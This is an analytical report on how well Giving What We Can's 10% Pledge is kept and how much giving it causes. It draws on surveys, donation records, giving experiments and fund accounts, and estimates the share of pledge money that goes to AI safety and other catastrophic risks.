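Ruth, the hypothetical pledger who earns $80,000 and owes $8,000 a year, could keep her pledge without being counted as recording donations, or be counted without keeping it. If she gives the full $8,000 directly to an AI safety charity and never reports it, she adds to the attrition figures. Some real pledgers do this, including at least one who has kept the pledge for ten years and barely reported anything. If she logs a single gift of $50 and gives nothing else, she counts as recording. If she set up a monthly report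 in 2019 and stopped giving in 2021, she could still have been counted as recording in 2023.

Annual records also undercount the people keeping the pledge when some save up their gifts. If everyone in a group gave three years' worth of donations every third year, with equal numbers giving each year, only a third would record a gift in any one year, though all were keeping the pledge. This probably explains part of the low annual rate. It is a poor explanation for the fall from year 0, because saving up would have to become much more common the longer pledgers had been members.

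The records therefore don't establish a firm upper or lower limit on the share of pledgers who kept their pledge. In 2023, about 35% of those who had pledged before that year recorded a gift. The share who gave a tenth of their income could be higher, if many people gave without recording it, or lower, if many of those who recorded a gift gave less than they had promised. When GWWC asked people who hadn't recorded gifts what they had given, the answers ranged from nothing to large sums.

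Income data would show whether pledgers who log all their gifts gave the share they pledged, but pledgers do not have to report their incomes, and Giving What We Can's published analysis does not compare gifts with incomes. The size of a gift is little help by itself, because a recorded $3,200 could be 10% of a junior researcher's pay or 2% of a lawyer's.

The $28.5 million that GWWC recorded in 2023 comes to about $3,500 for each of the 8,100 pledgers, which is a tenth of a $35,000 income. If their average income was $70,000, the records contain about half of what they had promised to give. Without the 18 major pledgers, the average falls to about $2,750, a tenth of $27,500. Because large donors can make up for others who give nothing, most pledgers could have given less than they promised even if the total had reached a tenth of the group's combined income.

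## Surveys and experiments: unrecorded giving and whether the pledge changes what people give

About 5,300 of the 8,100 people who had taken the 10% Pledge before 2023 recorded no gift that year. Some of them gave without telling GWWC, which can only find out how many by asking. GWWC has also asked pledgers what they would have given if they had never come across it, because donation records can't show this. Many pledgers answer neither question, so the results depend heavily on what GWWC assumes about them.

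### Do silent pledgers give anyway?

For its evaluation of 2023 and 2024, GWWC emailed 825 pledgers to ask whether its record of their 2023 donations was right. They could answer with one click in the email. Whitfield sorted them into four groups by recorded donations: nothing, up to $5,000, $5,000 to $25,000, and more than $25,000. The response rate was 70% in the top group and 10% among people with nothing on record.

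That 10% was 48 of 475 people. Twenty of them confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities in 2023, and the other 28 said the record was wrong. The 23 who supplied a figure had given an average of about $4,760.

Whitfield calculated that if everyone in the silent group had given about $4,500, GWWC's records would be missing almost $25 million, which is more than the rest of the survey's population had recorded. Whitfield thought this implausible. The calculation also seems to apply the average for people who corrected their records to everyone, including those who had confirmed giving nothing. The average unrecorded amount across all 48 replies is about $2,800, which would put the silent group's total at about $15 million. That would still be nearly two fifths of everything these pledgers gave.

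To see whether people who had ignored the survey differed from those who answered, GWWC wrote again to 50 of them who had no recorded donations, and also contacted 25 through LinkedIn. Eight replied, and six of them gave a figure, which was zero in each case. Of the other two, one had donated but wasn't sure how much had gone to highly effective charities, and the other had, as far as they knew, given to such charities. Whitfield left both out of the analysis because their answers weren't definite enough.

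Excluding the two vague replies, 20 of 48 respondents to the first survey had given nothing, compared with all 6 in the follow-up. A Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a probability below 1% of a difference this large arising by chance. Whitfield concluded that people who hadn't given were much less likely to answer the first time. However, the result depends heavily on how the vague replies are treated. Counting the second as a donor raises the probability to about 4%, and counting both raises it to about 13%, which most researchers would not treat as significant.

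The response rate among known donors offers another way to estimate how many silent pledgers give. Only 47% of people who had donated through GWWC's platform in 2023, whose gifts GWWC could verify, answered the first survey, so not answering is weak evidence of not giving. If silent donors answered at the same rate, the 28 who replied would represent about 60 donors among the 475, or 13%.

The table shows what different assumptions imply for the whole membership. It assumes that the 35% of pledgers who recorded a gift in 2023 reported their giving accurately.

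| Assumption | Silent pledgers who gave in 2023 | All pledgers who gave in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who ignored the first survey gave | 6% | 39% |
| Silent donors answered as often as platform donors | 13% | 43% |
| A quarter of those who ignored it gave (2 of the 8 follow-up replies) | 28% | 53% |
| Those who ignored it gave as often as those who answered | 58% | 73% |

Whitfield estimates that about 5% of silent pledgers and 40% of all pledgers gave, which is close to the first row. (The evaluation describes 40% as the share who may not be donating, but its calculation implies 60%.) Whitfield thinks at least a few silent pledgers gave, since some will never have seen the email. The last row is hard to believe too, because people who kept their pledge have less reason to avoid a question about it. The middle rows are the most plausible, and in both, most silent pledgers gave nothing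 that year.

Whitfield's summary is therefore fair in saying that the surveys found no "meaningful signal" that most silent pledgers are donating. But some certainly are, since several pledgers have said in online discussions that they give and don't report it. One hadn't got round to reporting for a few years, and another didn't see reporting as a core part of the pledge. People who join discussions about pledge retention are probably among GWWC's most engaged members, so their comments are a poor guide to how common unreported giving is.

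A third pledger in the same position had moved away from registered charities towards unusual one-off gifts, which didn't always add up to 10%. GWWC's survey asked about highly effective charities, so someone who had funded an individual AI safety researcher might have answered "nothing" or, like the follow-up respondent, not known which gifts counted.

Most people who answered the follow-up said they either meant to give in future or had lacked the income in 2023. Whitfield suspects that people who still intend to keep the pledge were more likely to reply, so some of those who didn't may have given up on it.

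### Why the recording coefficient fell

GWWC uses the survey to calculate its recording coefficient, which it multiplies by recorded pledge donations to estimate true donations. For each group, Whitfield estimated the total correction among people who said their record was wrong, then divided it by the number of people GWWC had invited, including those who never replied. This assumes that the records of people who didn't reply are right on average, with unreported gifts and recorded gifts that were never made cancelling out.

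| Recorded in 2023 | Pledgers invited | Said the record was wrong | Average correction per person invited | Pledgers in the population | Estimated missing donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 475 | 28 | $281 | 5,274 | $1.48 million |
| Up to $5,000 | 184 | 21 | $1,260 | 1,726 | $2.18 million |
| $5,000–25,000 | 78 | 5 | −$169 | 929 | −$0.16 million |
| Over $25,000 | 88 | 3 | $11 | 182 | $0.002 million |

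In the first row, 28 people gave about $4,760 each, for a total of $133,000. That averages $281 for each of the 475 people invited. Applying this average to the 5,274 silent pledgers gives $1.48 million. Unrecorded giving across all four groups comes to $3.5 million. Adding this to the $23.6 million on record gives a total that is 115% of the recorded amount, so the coefficient is 115%.

Most of the missing money comes from the second group, people who had recorded a little, and the evidence for it is thin because only 14 of them supplied a corrected figure. GWWC had $27,900 on record for those 14, and they said they had given $182,500. In the third group, four people had given $31,800, a quarter less than the $42,300 on record. Whitfield acknowledges that repeating the survey could produce a much higher or lower estimate, depending on which donors happened to be in it.

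The assumption about silent non-respondents matters just as much. If silent donors replied at the same 47% rate as platform donors, the coefficient would be about 122%. If the 48 silent pledgers who replied were typical of all 5,274, it would be about 171%.

GWWC gave the 115% estimate half the weight in its coefficient for ordinary pledgers. It gave 20% to the same survey's question about donations over the whole pledge, which produced 129%, and another 20% to a separate survey of people who had recorded something in 2023, which produced 108%. The remaining 10% went to the previous evaluation's result, 127%. The weighted average is 118%. The coefficient for major pledgers is only 102%, which is unsurprising because GWWC chose them for having recorded so much. Major pledgers gave 22% of the recorded money, and including them lowers the overall coefficient to 114%.

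Almost all of the fall from the previous evaluation's coefficient of 127% comes from Whitfield's decision to assume no net error among people who didn't reply, and from the separate figure for major pledgers. GWWC had previously divided what respondents said they gave by what they had recorded, and applied the ratio to everyone. That method gives 128% with the older survey and 131% with the newer one, so the fall doesn't mean that pledgers have become better at reporting.

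The coefficient could also be below 114%. Whitfield's conservative version is 100%, because a sceptic might expect forgotten monthly reports to offset the gifts that pledgers never log. There is some evidence for this, as pledgers whose only entries were recurring reports answered the survey much less often than others who had recorded gifts. Whitfield thinks it more likely than not that, among people who record gifts, the records of those who ignored the survey need a smaller upward correction than the records of those who answered.

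### What pledgers say they would have given anyway

The counterfactual coefficient is GWWC's estimate of the share of donations that it caused. Its main source is a survey of people who had recorded gifts in 2023, in which GWWC asked what fraction of their pledge donations to high-impact charities they would still have made if they had "never encountered GWWC". Of the 261 people who answered, 17 chose "I really have no idea". Whitfield converted the other 244 answers into shares of each person's donations:

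| Without GWWC, the pledger would have given | Share credited to GWWC |
|---|---|
| More (at least 110% of actual donations) | −100% |
| About the same (90–110%) | 0% |
| A bit less (60–90%) | 25% |
| Roughly half as much (40–60%) | 50% |
| A lot less (10–40%) | 75% |
| Close to none (up to 10%) | 95% |

Ruth gives $8,000 a year and would have given $6,000 without the pledge, so she would answer "a bit less". GWWC would credit itself with a quarter of her giving, or $2,000, which is correct. She would choose the same answer if she would otherwise have given $5,000 or $7,000, and GWWC would still claim $2,000, although the true effect would be $3,000 or $1,000. These errors may largely cancel out over many donors.

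The −100% for people who would have given more is a guess. Only three people chose that answer, none of them explained it, and Whitfield assumed they would have given twice as much.

GWWC then has to decide what to assume about people who didn't answer. It supposes that its influence on them was half as large as on respondents, and for its conservative estimate a quarter as large. For a group of donors of similar size, the coefficient *C* is

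*C = c × [s + h × (1 − s)]*

where *c* is the share of respondents' donations that GWWC caused, *s* is the share of the sampled donations that came from respondents, and *h* is the influence on non-respondents relative to respondents.

In the fourth of the survey's five groups, the average gift was $9,700. Pledgers who answered had recorded $724,000 in donations, and their answers implied that GWWC had caused $482,000 of it, so *c* is 67%. Respondents accounted for 41% of the donations in the sample. GWWC assumes that it caused half of 67%, about 33%, of the remaining donations (*h* = 0.5). The coefficient is therefore 0.67 × (0.41 + 0.5 × 0.59), or 47%. It would be 37% if *h* were a quarter, 67% if non-respondents were just as influenced as respondents, and 27% if GWWC had no effect on them.

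The five groups average 40.2%. In the recording accuracy survey, GWWC asked for a dollar figure instead of a range, and 130 usable replies gave 37.6%. Whitfield combined these with the previous evaluation's 26.0%, giving the older figure little weight, and arrived at 37.3% for general pledgers.

To estimate how much of major pledgers' giving it had caused, GWWC contacted 29 of its largest donors, and 19 answered at least the first question. It excluded two who averaged more than $1 million a year. The other 17 gave a combined $3.5 million a year and credited GWWC with about $577,000 of it, or 16%. A discount for non-respondents reduces this to 13.7%. Major pledgers gave about a fifth of the estimated true donations in 2023, and weighting their result by that share gives an overall coefficient of 32.7%.

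Ramiro, a pledger, complained that GWWC took too much credit for members' giving. Whitfield replied that GWWC claims credit for only a third of pledge donations, the share its surveys suggest it caused, and counts unrecorded gifts only where it has survey evidence for them.

GWWC also surveyed companies that had taken its Company Pledge, but only 15 estimated how much GWWC had influenced their giving. Those 15 gave about $24,000 a year on average, and by their estimates GWWC had caused about $4,000 of it. Of the companies that replied, the one with the most recorded donations didn't answer the question about influence. Whitfield left the Company Pledge out of GWWC's overall results.

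### Large donors report less influence

| Average gift in 2023 | Survey | Share GWWC caused, respondents only | After the 50% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $208,000 (yearly average over the pledge) | Major donors | 16% | 14% |
| $120,000 | Counterfactual | 41% | 33% |
| $69,000 | Recording accuracy | 43% | 33% |
| $43,000 | Counterfactual | 39% | 32% |
| $19,000 | Counterfactual | 60% | 46% |
| $10,000 | Recording accuracy | 67% | 45% |
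| $9,700 | Counterfactual | 67% | 47% |
| $3,200 | Counterfactual | 68% | 43% |
| $2,400 | Recording accuracy | 56% | 33% |

Pledgers who give more than about $40,000 a year credit GWWC with roughly 40% of their donations, and those who give less credit it with 55–70%. Major pledgers credit it with a far smaller share than either group. The pattern is weaker after GWWC discounts the figures for non-response, because small donors were less likely to answer and GWWC therefore discounts their groups' figures more.

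A survey of people who give through the platform without a pledge is evidence against the pattern being caused by who replied. That could happen if the small donors who answer a GWWC survey are unusually devoted to it, while large donors answer whether or not they care about it much. But response rates in this survey were close to 30% for every size of donor except the smallest, and the largest donors still credited GWWC with only 10% of their giving, compared with 31–43% in the other groups. Large donors may have had stronger reasons to give before they came across GWWC.

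This is a reason to be cautious about applying the 32.7% to AI safety. A figure closer to 13.7% may be more accurate if a few large donors provide most of the pledge money for AI safety, while 40% or more could be reasonable if the money comes from many junior researchers giving a few thousand dollars each. Whitfield's calculations don't break the coefficient down by cause.

### How much weight the answers can bear

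People find it hard to say what they would have done if they had never come across GWWC. Someone who signed the pledge at 24 and is now 35 has to imagine eleven years of different friends, reading and habits. People might also overstate GWWC's influence to please it, or say they would have given anyway to look generous. Whitfield doesn't know which bias is stronger, and suggests comparing the answers with evidence from outside the surveys in future.

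The answers also include the effect of GWWC's website, events and charity recommendations, because the question was about never encountering GWWC, rather than never taking the pledge. Roughly 15% of pledgers who said that GWWC had influenced their giving did not list the pledge as a factor. The pledge itself must therefore have caused somewhat less than 32.7% of donations.

The question also groups all high-impact charities together. Suppose a donor would always have given $10,000 a year to malaria charities, and GWWC persuaded her to give it to AI safety instead. She would answer "about the same", and GWWC would claim no credit, even though AI safety gained $10,000 a year. GWWC's advice can also move money out of AI safety. The surveys can't show whether AI safety gains or loses from such switches.

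GWWC also takes credit for a donor's whole gift when GWWC was one of several necessary causes. If someone would have given nothing without both GWWC and the charity evaluator GiveWell, GWWC counts the full gift, and GiveWell could do the same. Whitfield argues that this gives GWWC the right incentive, since the full amount would be lost if GWWC neglected the donor. But adding GWWC's figure to those of other groups that influence AI safety donors would count some of the money more than once.

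The results for large donors are especially noisy because so few of them responded. The survey's top group gave an average of $120,000 each, and its respondents gave $1.17 million in total, so there were only about ten respondents. If one donor of average size had answered "close to none" instead of "about the same", the respondents' figure for that group would have risen by about ten percentage points. Whitfield attributes much of the increase in the general pledgers' coefficient since the previous evaluation to this kind of noise, and the rest to a change in method. GWWC had previously based its discount for non-response on the number of people who didn't reply, whereas Whitfield based it on the amount of money they gave. This made the discount smaller because large donors reply more often.

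No strong evidence supports the 50% discount, which Whitfield kept from the previous evaluation for lack of a better method. In the main survey, the coefficient for general pledgers would be 55% if non-respondents were as influenced as respondents, and about 26% if GWWC had no effect on them. GWWC's 40% is near the middle of this range. CEARCH, an outside research group that has modelled the value of GWWC's pledges, uses a counterfactual adjustment of 45% in one of its calculations, so outside estimates are not always lower than GWWC's own.

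Other organisations that raise money for effective charities have the same difficulty. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, held a webinar with the funder Coefficient Giving on a more standardised way to measure how much of this giving is additional. A shared method would make the groups' figures easier to compare, but the figures would still have the same biases if the method relied on donors' own accounts.

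### What changed in the 2025 evaluation

Whitfield accepted that leaving out pledgers who averaged more than $1 million a year might understate GWWC's effect in 2023–2024. In its 2025 evaluation, GWWC reported growing evidence that it influences some very large donors. Several pledgers now giving $1 million or more a year said that GWWC affects how much they give. The executive summary doesn't give the number of donors or the size of the effect, but even a small effect would matter. If GWWC caused 10% of a $1 million gift, that $100,000 would equal the giving it causes among about 34 ordinary pledge donors who each give $7,900 and attribute 37.3% of that to GWWC.

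The evidence is still only a few self-reports, and the two groups of donors differ slightly. The earlier rule applied to people who averaged more than $1 million over their whole pledge, while the new finding is about people giving at that level now. Someone who recently became rich could be in only the second group. They might also have taken the pledge on an ordinary salary, which would make it more plausible that the pledge influenced what they did with the money.

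GWWC also says it caused 35% more pledge donations to high-impact charities in 2025 than in the year before. This estimate depends on the same kind of survey answers, so the increase could have come from pledgers giving more or from GWWC crediting itself with a larger share of what they gave.

### Experiments on promises to give

An experiment can compare people who had the chance to pledge with similar people who didn't, without asking anyone to guess what they would otherwise have given. For *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), Andreoni and Serra-Garcia recruited 512 people at the University of California, San Diego, for two sessions a week apart, and asked them to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. They divided participants into three groups. The first could give at once or refuse. The second could refuse or agree to give the following week, when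 the researchers would ask them to confirm. The third could give at once, agree to give later, or refuse.

The experimenters avoided the word "pledge" because people disagree about how binding a pledge is. Participants who chose to give later were told that they would make their final decision the next week.

| Offer | Gave at once | Promised to give later | Broke the promise | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
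| Give now or refuse | 31% | – | – | 31% |
| Promise or refuse | – | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Give now, promise or refuse | 21% | 48% | 71% | 35% |
| The same, with a thank-you email after a promise | 21% | 48% | 48% | about 46% |

The option to promise doubled the share of people who said yes, but the share who gave rose by only about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Promises were least reliable when people could also have given immediately, because the most willing donors did so and the people who promised instead were less sure.

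Andreoni and Serra-Garcia explain this with the discomfort of refusing. If people cared only about the gift and its cost, nobody would promise, since someone who thought the gift worthwhile would rather make it today. If people also got satisfaction from deciding to give, they might promise now and pay later, but they would keep their word. If they are also embarrassed to say no to a fundraiser, they can use a promise to put off refusing. Concern about their image explains why some people still give at once, since this makes them look more generous than promising does.

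In the third group, a thank-you email on the day of the promise cut the share who broke their word from 71% to 48%. With the email, giving was also 15 percentage points higher than among people who could only give at once or refuse. The first difference is of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05) and rests on fewer than 100 promises, while the second has much stronger statistical support. When promising was the only way to give, the email had no clear effect. People in the third group who received it also said they felt more pressure to donate, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

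These results can be expressed as the share of donations caused, like GWWC's counterfactual coefficient. Without the email, 35% gave and 31% would have given anyway, so the option to promise caused about 11% of the donations. With the email, it caused about a third. The match with GWWC's 32.7% is a coincidence and doesn't support GWWC's estimate.

Other experiments also find many broken promises. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), a study of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate a small sum, 236 people agreed to give, but 22 of them gave less than they had promised and 88 gave nothing. The paper reports the share who gave nothing as 43%, although 88 out of 236 is 37%. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia cite a 2018 study by Fosgaard and Soetevent in which people broke a great many pledges, and work by Lacetera and colleagues in which people rarely made pledges that others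 could see but often kept the ones they made.

Breman's "Give more tomorrow" experiment (2011) is closer to GWWC's situation because its participants already gave regularly to charity. As Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) describe it in a separate article, these donors were more likely to raise their recurring donations when the increase would begin some weeks later. A recurring donation continues unless the donor stops it, whereas a participant in the $5 experiment had to say yes a second time. The 10% Pledge has no automatic payment, so it resembles the $5 promise in this respect unless the pledger sets up a monthly gift.

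Delay can also appeal to people because it lets them change their minds. In an earlier version of their work on the timing of gifts, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that donors wanted flexibility, whereas economists more often find that people want commitment. A substantial minority showed the opposite pattern and were tempted to give. GWWC's lifetime pledge is designed for people who want to bind themselves. If they are a minority of donors, a pledge could work well for those who sign it and still do little for everyone else.

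### From five dollars to a lifetime

The rates of broken promises in these experiments shouldn't be applied to GWWC's members. The participants in San Diego had come to take part in a study and met an unexpected request, while most pledgers sought out GWWC and chose to make a public promise. Many pledgers were probably giving already, so the keenest donors may be the ones who sign, whereas in the experiment they gave at once and skipped the promise. On the other hand, the participants only had to stay willing to give up $5 for a week, while Ruth has to stay willing to give $8,000 a year until she retires.

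The experiments are more useful as a warning about what to count. The number of people who said yes was a very poor measure of the money raised, and a pledge that many people kept could still have added little, because some of them would have given anyway. Both problems apply to a lifetime pledge, whatever its rates are. The thank-you result also suggests that contact after signing may matter, which is relevant because the pledge's members stop recording gifts fastest after the first year. But the email worked within a week, and nobody has shown that a reminder still has an effect after ten years.

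GWWC could run a more relevant experiment itself. It could randomly select half of the donors who use its platform but haven't pledged, invite them to pledge, and compare what the two halves give over the next five years. The comparison would have to include invited donors who declined, because otherwise the keenest donors would again be concentrated in one group. GWWC would also need to ask both halves about gifts made elsewhere, because people who pledge get a dashboard for recording those gifts and could appear more generous just because they report more.

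## Recipient lists and fund accounts: the share that goes to AI and other catastrophic risks

*GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* reports that slightly more than 10% of the donations Giving What We Can (GWWC) recorded in those years went to "creating a better future", the cause category that then included AI risk. The figure covers both pledgers and other donors. The summaries of GWWC's two later evaluations give no percentage for any cause, so estimating what pledgers now give to AI safety requires combining the older split with survey data and the accounts of the Risks and Resilience Fund.

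### How GWWC sorts the money

For the 2023–2024 evaluation, Whitfield and colleagues listed every organisation that received a recorded pledge donation in those two years. They classified the 100 that received the most, which together received $49.3 million, or 77.8% of the total. To represent the remaining recipients, they drew a random sample of 30, in which organisations that received more were more likely to be chosen. They assigned each recipient by hand to one of five causes: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks, climate change, and building the effective giving and effective altruism movements.

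The percentages imply a total of about $63.4 million over the two years, with $14.1 million going to recipients outside the top 100. The 30 recipients in the random sample received only $0.8 million of that. If three of the 30 worked on catastrophic risks, the true share among all the smaller recipients could be from about 2% to 27%, or $150,000 to $1.9 million a year. Individual researchers and new groups are unlikely to be among the 100 largest recipients, so this uncertainty may matter more for AI safety than for global health.

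Whitfield also seems to have given the larger recipients in this sample too much weight, by making them more likely to be drawn and then weighting the results by dollars. Suppose one charity received $100,000 and ten others received $10,000 each. The large charity has half the money and would come up in about half the draws, so counting draws would give the right share. Weighting the draws by dollars as well would put its share at about 91%.

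GWWC also used whatever recipient names pledgers had entered this time, though in its previous evaluation it had tried to merge different names for the same organisation. An AI safety group that some donors report under its full name and others under its initials would count as two recipients and could miss the top 100.

GWWC used the same lists to calculate its effectiveness coefficient, the share of donations going to recipients that it counts as highly effective. It sorted recipients into tiers, which would treat four possible gifts from Ruth, the hypothetical pledger, as follows:

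| Ruth's gift in 2024 | GWWC's tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Future Fund | Top | GWWC recommended it that year |
| An AI safety charity on GWWC's platform | Standout | GWWC supports it but doesn't recommend it |
| An independent AI safety researcher | Unknown | No evaluator recommends the researcher |
| Her donor-advised fund | Left out | The final recipient isn't known |

A recipient can also reach the standout tier if an evaluator such as GiveWell recommends it, or if it makes an important contribution to effective giving, for example by raising money for effective charities in one country. GWWC's best guess counts both top and standout recipients as highly effective. By that test, 91.1% of the money given to the 100 largest recipients was well directed, compared with 52.4% in the random sample:

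*0.778 × 91.1% + 0.222 × 52.4% = 82.5%*

Whitfield assumed that unrecorded donations were half as likely as recorded ones to go to highly effective recipients, because people who don't use GWWC's platform may disagree with it about which charities are effective. Including unrecorded donations lowers the coefficient to 77.4%. It was 81% in the evaluation of 2020–2022.

The conservative version, which counts only the top tier, fell much further, from 67% to 50%. This drop probably comes mainly from changes in GWWC's recommendations, not in donors' giving. GWWC recommended more than 20 charities and more than 10 funds in 2023, but only five of each in 2024, after it changed its research method. Identical gifts made in the two years could therefore fall into different tiers.

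The coefficient is a poor measure of how well pledgers fund AI safety. GWWC labels a recipient "unknown" when it has no indication that the recipient meets its bar, so an "unknown" recipient may still be effective. The coefficient can also err in the opposite direction, because it treats every recipient above the bar as equally good. CEARCH's *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness*, a model built on the 2020–2022 evaluation, argues that an effectiveness adjustment should reflect how much top and standout charities differ, and uses 56% instead of 81%. But CEARCH expresses its results in dollars given to GiveWell's charities, so the 56% doesn't show how effective the AI donations are.

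Whitfield said of the 2025 evaluation that GWWC sorts charities into two groups partly to stay roughly neutral between causes. Someone with a particular worldview, Whitfield added, should therefore think GWWC's results are worth less than they appear. A donor who cares only about AI safety would put little value on most of the 77%.

### The split by cause

Whitfield presents the split for 2023–2024 in charts, and the text gives no dollar amount or percentage for any cause. The same is true of Giving What We Can's executive summary for 2025. The written evidence on the split is therefore at least four years old. To find out which AI organisations are among the 100 largest recipients, readers have to consult the classification sheet that GWWC has published for each evaluation.

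In 2020–2022, nearly 60% of recorded donations went to improving human wellbeing, slightly below 10% to animal welfare and slightly above 10% to creating a better future. About 20% went to unknown causes or to several at once. If that 20% was split among the three causes in the same proportions as the rest, creating a better future received about 13% of the total.

These figures include donors who had never pledged, so pledgers may have split their donations differently. Giving What We Can also counted large donors' gifts, so a few dozen people could have shifted any of these percentages by several points.

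GWWC said it had no clear view of what, if anything, it should do about the split, because it generally doesn't rank these causes. It thought the figures could help it decide how prominently to present each cause and how much research time to spend on it. GWWC doesn't see a shift of money from malaria to AI safety as a gain or a loss, which may be one reason it has never reported AI separately.

### Gifts that could change the picture

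In the 2023–2024 data, GWWC left out gifts to donor-advised funds, entries such as "Total donations in 2023" that name no recipient, and gifts to programmes that had closed before the donation date. It assumed that this money would be split between causes in the same proportions as the rest. Whitfield thought this reasonable but acknowledged that it might be wrong. People with donor-advised funds tend to be richer than other donors, and large donors may favour different causes from small ones.

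The rule on closed programmes could soon affect AI safety more than other causes. The two funds that GWWC recommended for catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, are closing in 2026. If pledgers forget to cancel monthly reports of gifts to these funds, GWWC would have to leave those entries out of the split as well. The new annual confirmation rule should keep the number of such entries small.

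Very large donors matter more. GWWC excluded a $10 million gift to the Giving Green Fund, which supports climate work, from its figures for people without a pledge. The donations it did include came to about $23 million over two years. With the gift included, climate would have received at least 30% of the total.

A single pledger could do the same for AI safety. GWWC probably excluded the largest pledge donor of 2023, who gave $7 million. If that money had gone to AI safety, including it would have raised the share for catastrophic risks in 2023–2024 by about nine or ten percentage points.

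The global catastrophic risks category includes risks other than AI, so its total overstates giving to AI safety. But GWWC has a separate category for organisations that build the effective altruism movement, and some of them recruit people into AI safety. For example, a gift to a careers charity that steers its readers towards AI safety jobs would probably count as movement building.

### What the Effective Altruism Survey found

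The best independent data come from Rethink Priorities' Effective Altruism Survey, which has asked people how much they gave to particular charities. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 2,056 people reported giving a total of $10.7 million in 2019, but only 429 of them said where any of it went. Those 429 reported giving $1.70 million to global poverty, $645,000 to animal charities, $418,000 to AI and the long-term future, and $331,000 to effective altruism organisations.

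Rethink Priorities' online supplement *4 Donation* separates the 187 people in this group who had ever taken a GWWC pledge from the 241 who had not. The shares below are calculated from the average donation it gives for each cause. The first column shows GWWC's own figures for comparison.

| Cause | GWWC's recorded donations, 2020–2022 | Pledgers in the survey, 2019 | Others in the survey, 2019 |
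|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and wellbeing | Nearly 60% | 61% | 38% |
| Animal welfare | Just under 10% | 17% | 20% |
| AI and the long-term future | Just over 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Movement building | Not given | 10% | 9% |
| Other, unknown or several | About 20% | 4% | 17% |

Pledgers gave an average of $762 to AI and the long-term future, out of about $8,960 in total. They were nearly twice as likely as other respondents to give to this cause (25% against 13%), a statistically significant difference. But gifts from the 47 pledgers who gave to it averaged about $3,000, while those from the 31 other donors averaged about $8,900. This gap in average donations could easily be due to chance, because a few large gifts account for much of the other donors' total.

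The 9% is imprecise. The supplement has a column headed "Median" that appears from the code to contain standard errors. Its entry for pledgers' gifts to AI and the long-term future is $275, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $220 to $1,300. The share could then be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and this range is approximate because most people gave nothing to the cause and a few gave a lot.

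Rethink Priorities counted only two recipients under AI and the long-term future: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, and the Long-Term Future Fund. When respondents wrote in another AI organisation, their gifts to it were counted as "other". Even if all the money in "other" had gone to AI, the share would be only 12%. Some of it certainly didn't, because the code counts gifts to one global health fund under both "other" and global health.

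The survey's pledgers are probably unusual in other ways. Rethink Priorities cites estimates that only about 20% of GWWC's members fill in the survey. Those who do identify closely enough with effective altruism to answer a long questionnaire about it, so they have likely heard more about AI risk than someone who pledged after listening to a podcast about poverty. Among respondents who had ever pledged, reported their donations and earned more than $5,000, Rethink Priorities found that fewer than half said they had given 10% of their income in the past year, although some had only just signed.

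There is no newer wave to compare because the survey stopped asking about gifts to individual charities in 2020. In a reply under *Most recent EA giving prioritization survey*, a member of the survey team explained that they made this change to shorten the questionnaire and get more people to complete it. The person who had asked wanted up-to-date figures to answer critics who say that effective altruism is all about AI risk, and had been pointing them to the data for 2019.

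More recent waves measure which causes people consider most important. *EA Survey 2024* reports that respondents gave AI risks and global health the highest priority, and rated AI risks higher than in the previous survey. Such ratings are a poor guide to donations. The survey team member said that respondents in 2020 also ranked global poverty and AI very similarly, but reported giving four times as much to global poverty. Someone may think AI risk is the most important problem and still give to malaria charities, perhaps because they work on AI themselves or think large funders already cover it.

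Broader funding data may show a shift towards AI, but they are weak evidence about pledgers, who may give differently from the few institutions that make most of the grants. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which compiles grants from several funders, described AI and other long-term priorities as squeezing funding for global health in 2025. Its author warned that the figures for that year were rough and later stopped endorsing some of the post's observations.

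### What the Risks and Resilience Fund has paid out

Fund accounts are more recent and don't depend on anyone's memory. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists every payment the fund has made, in three currencies. The totals below are in dollars, converted at $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Year of payment | Dollars | Pounds | Euros | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
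| 2024 | $297,215 | £84,255 | – | $407,000 |
| 2025 | $897,144 | £239,553 | €71,301 | $1,291,000 |
| 2026, to July | $256,590 | £108,671 | €50,875 | $456,000 |
| Total | $1,450,948 | £432,479 | €122,176 | $2,154,000 |

All of this money has gone to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Over the whole period, the two funds received exactly the same amount in each currency, worth about $1.08 million each, though not always in the same round. For example, the Emerging Challenges Fund was paid in July 2025, but the Long-Term Future Fund didn't receive its share until December because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

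Grants more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, but one round accounts for much of the increase. In that round, the Emerging Challenges Fund received $325,000 in July 2025 and the Long-Term Future Fund received the same amount in December, which together make up half of the year's total. One donor or a few may have given most of this money. Without that round, the fund would have paid out about $640,000 in 2025, which is probably closer to the total for an ordinary year.

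These accounts don't show how much of the money came from pledgers, because anyone can give to the fund and GWWC's list of payments doesn't separate pledgers from other donors. The list also leaves out money that pledgers gave directly to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund or an AI safety charity. The fund's total could therefore be higher or lower than what pledgers give to reduce catastrophic risks.

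Donations to funds may represent newer pledgers' giving better than that of older ones. In its strategy for 2026, Giving What We Can (GWWC) said that its funds for each cause already attract a significant share of donations, particularly from new pledgers. GWWC designed each one as a single default for donors who couldn't choose between several recommended funds. For catastrophic risks it recommended only funds, not individual charities, because the field changes quickly and results are hard to measure. A new pledger who wants to support AI safety and follows GWWC's advice would therefore give to a fund, while someone who has followed the field for ten years may prefer a particular research group.

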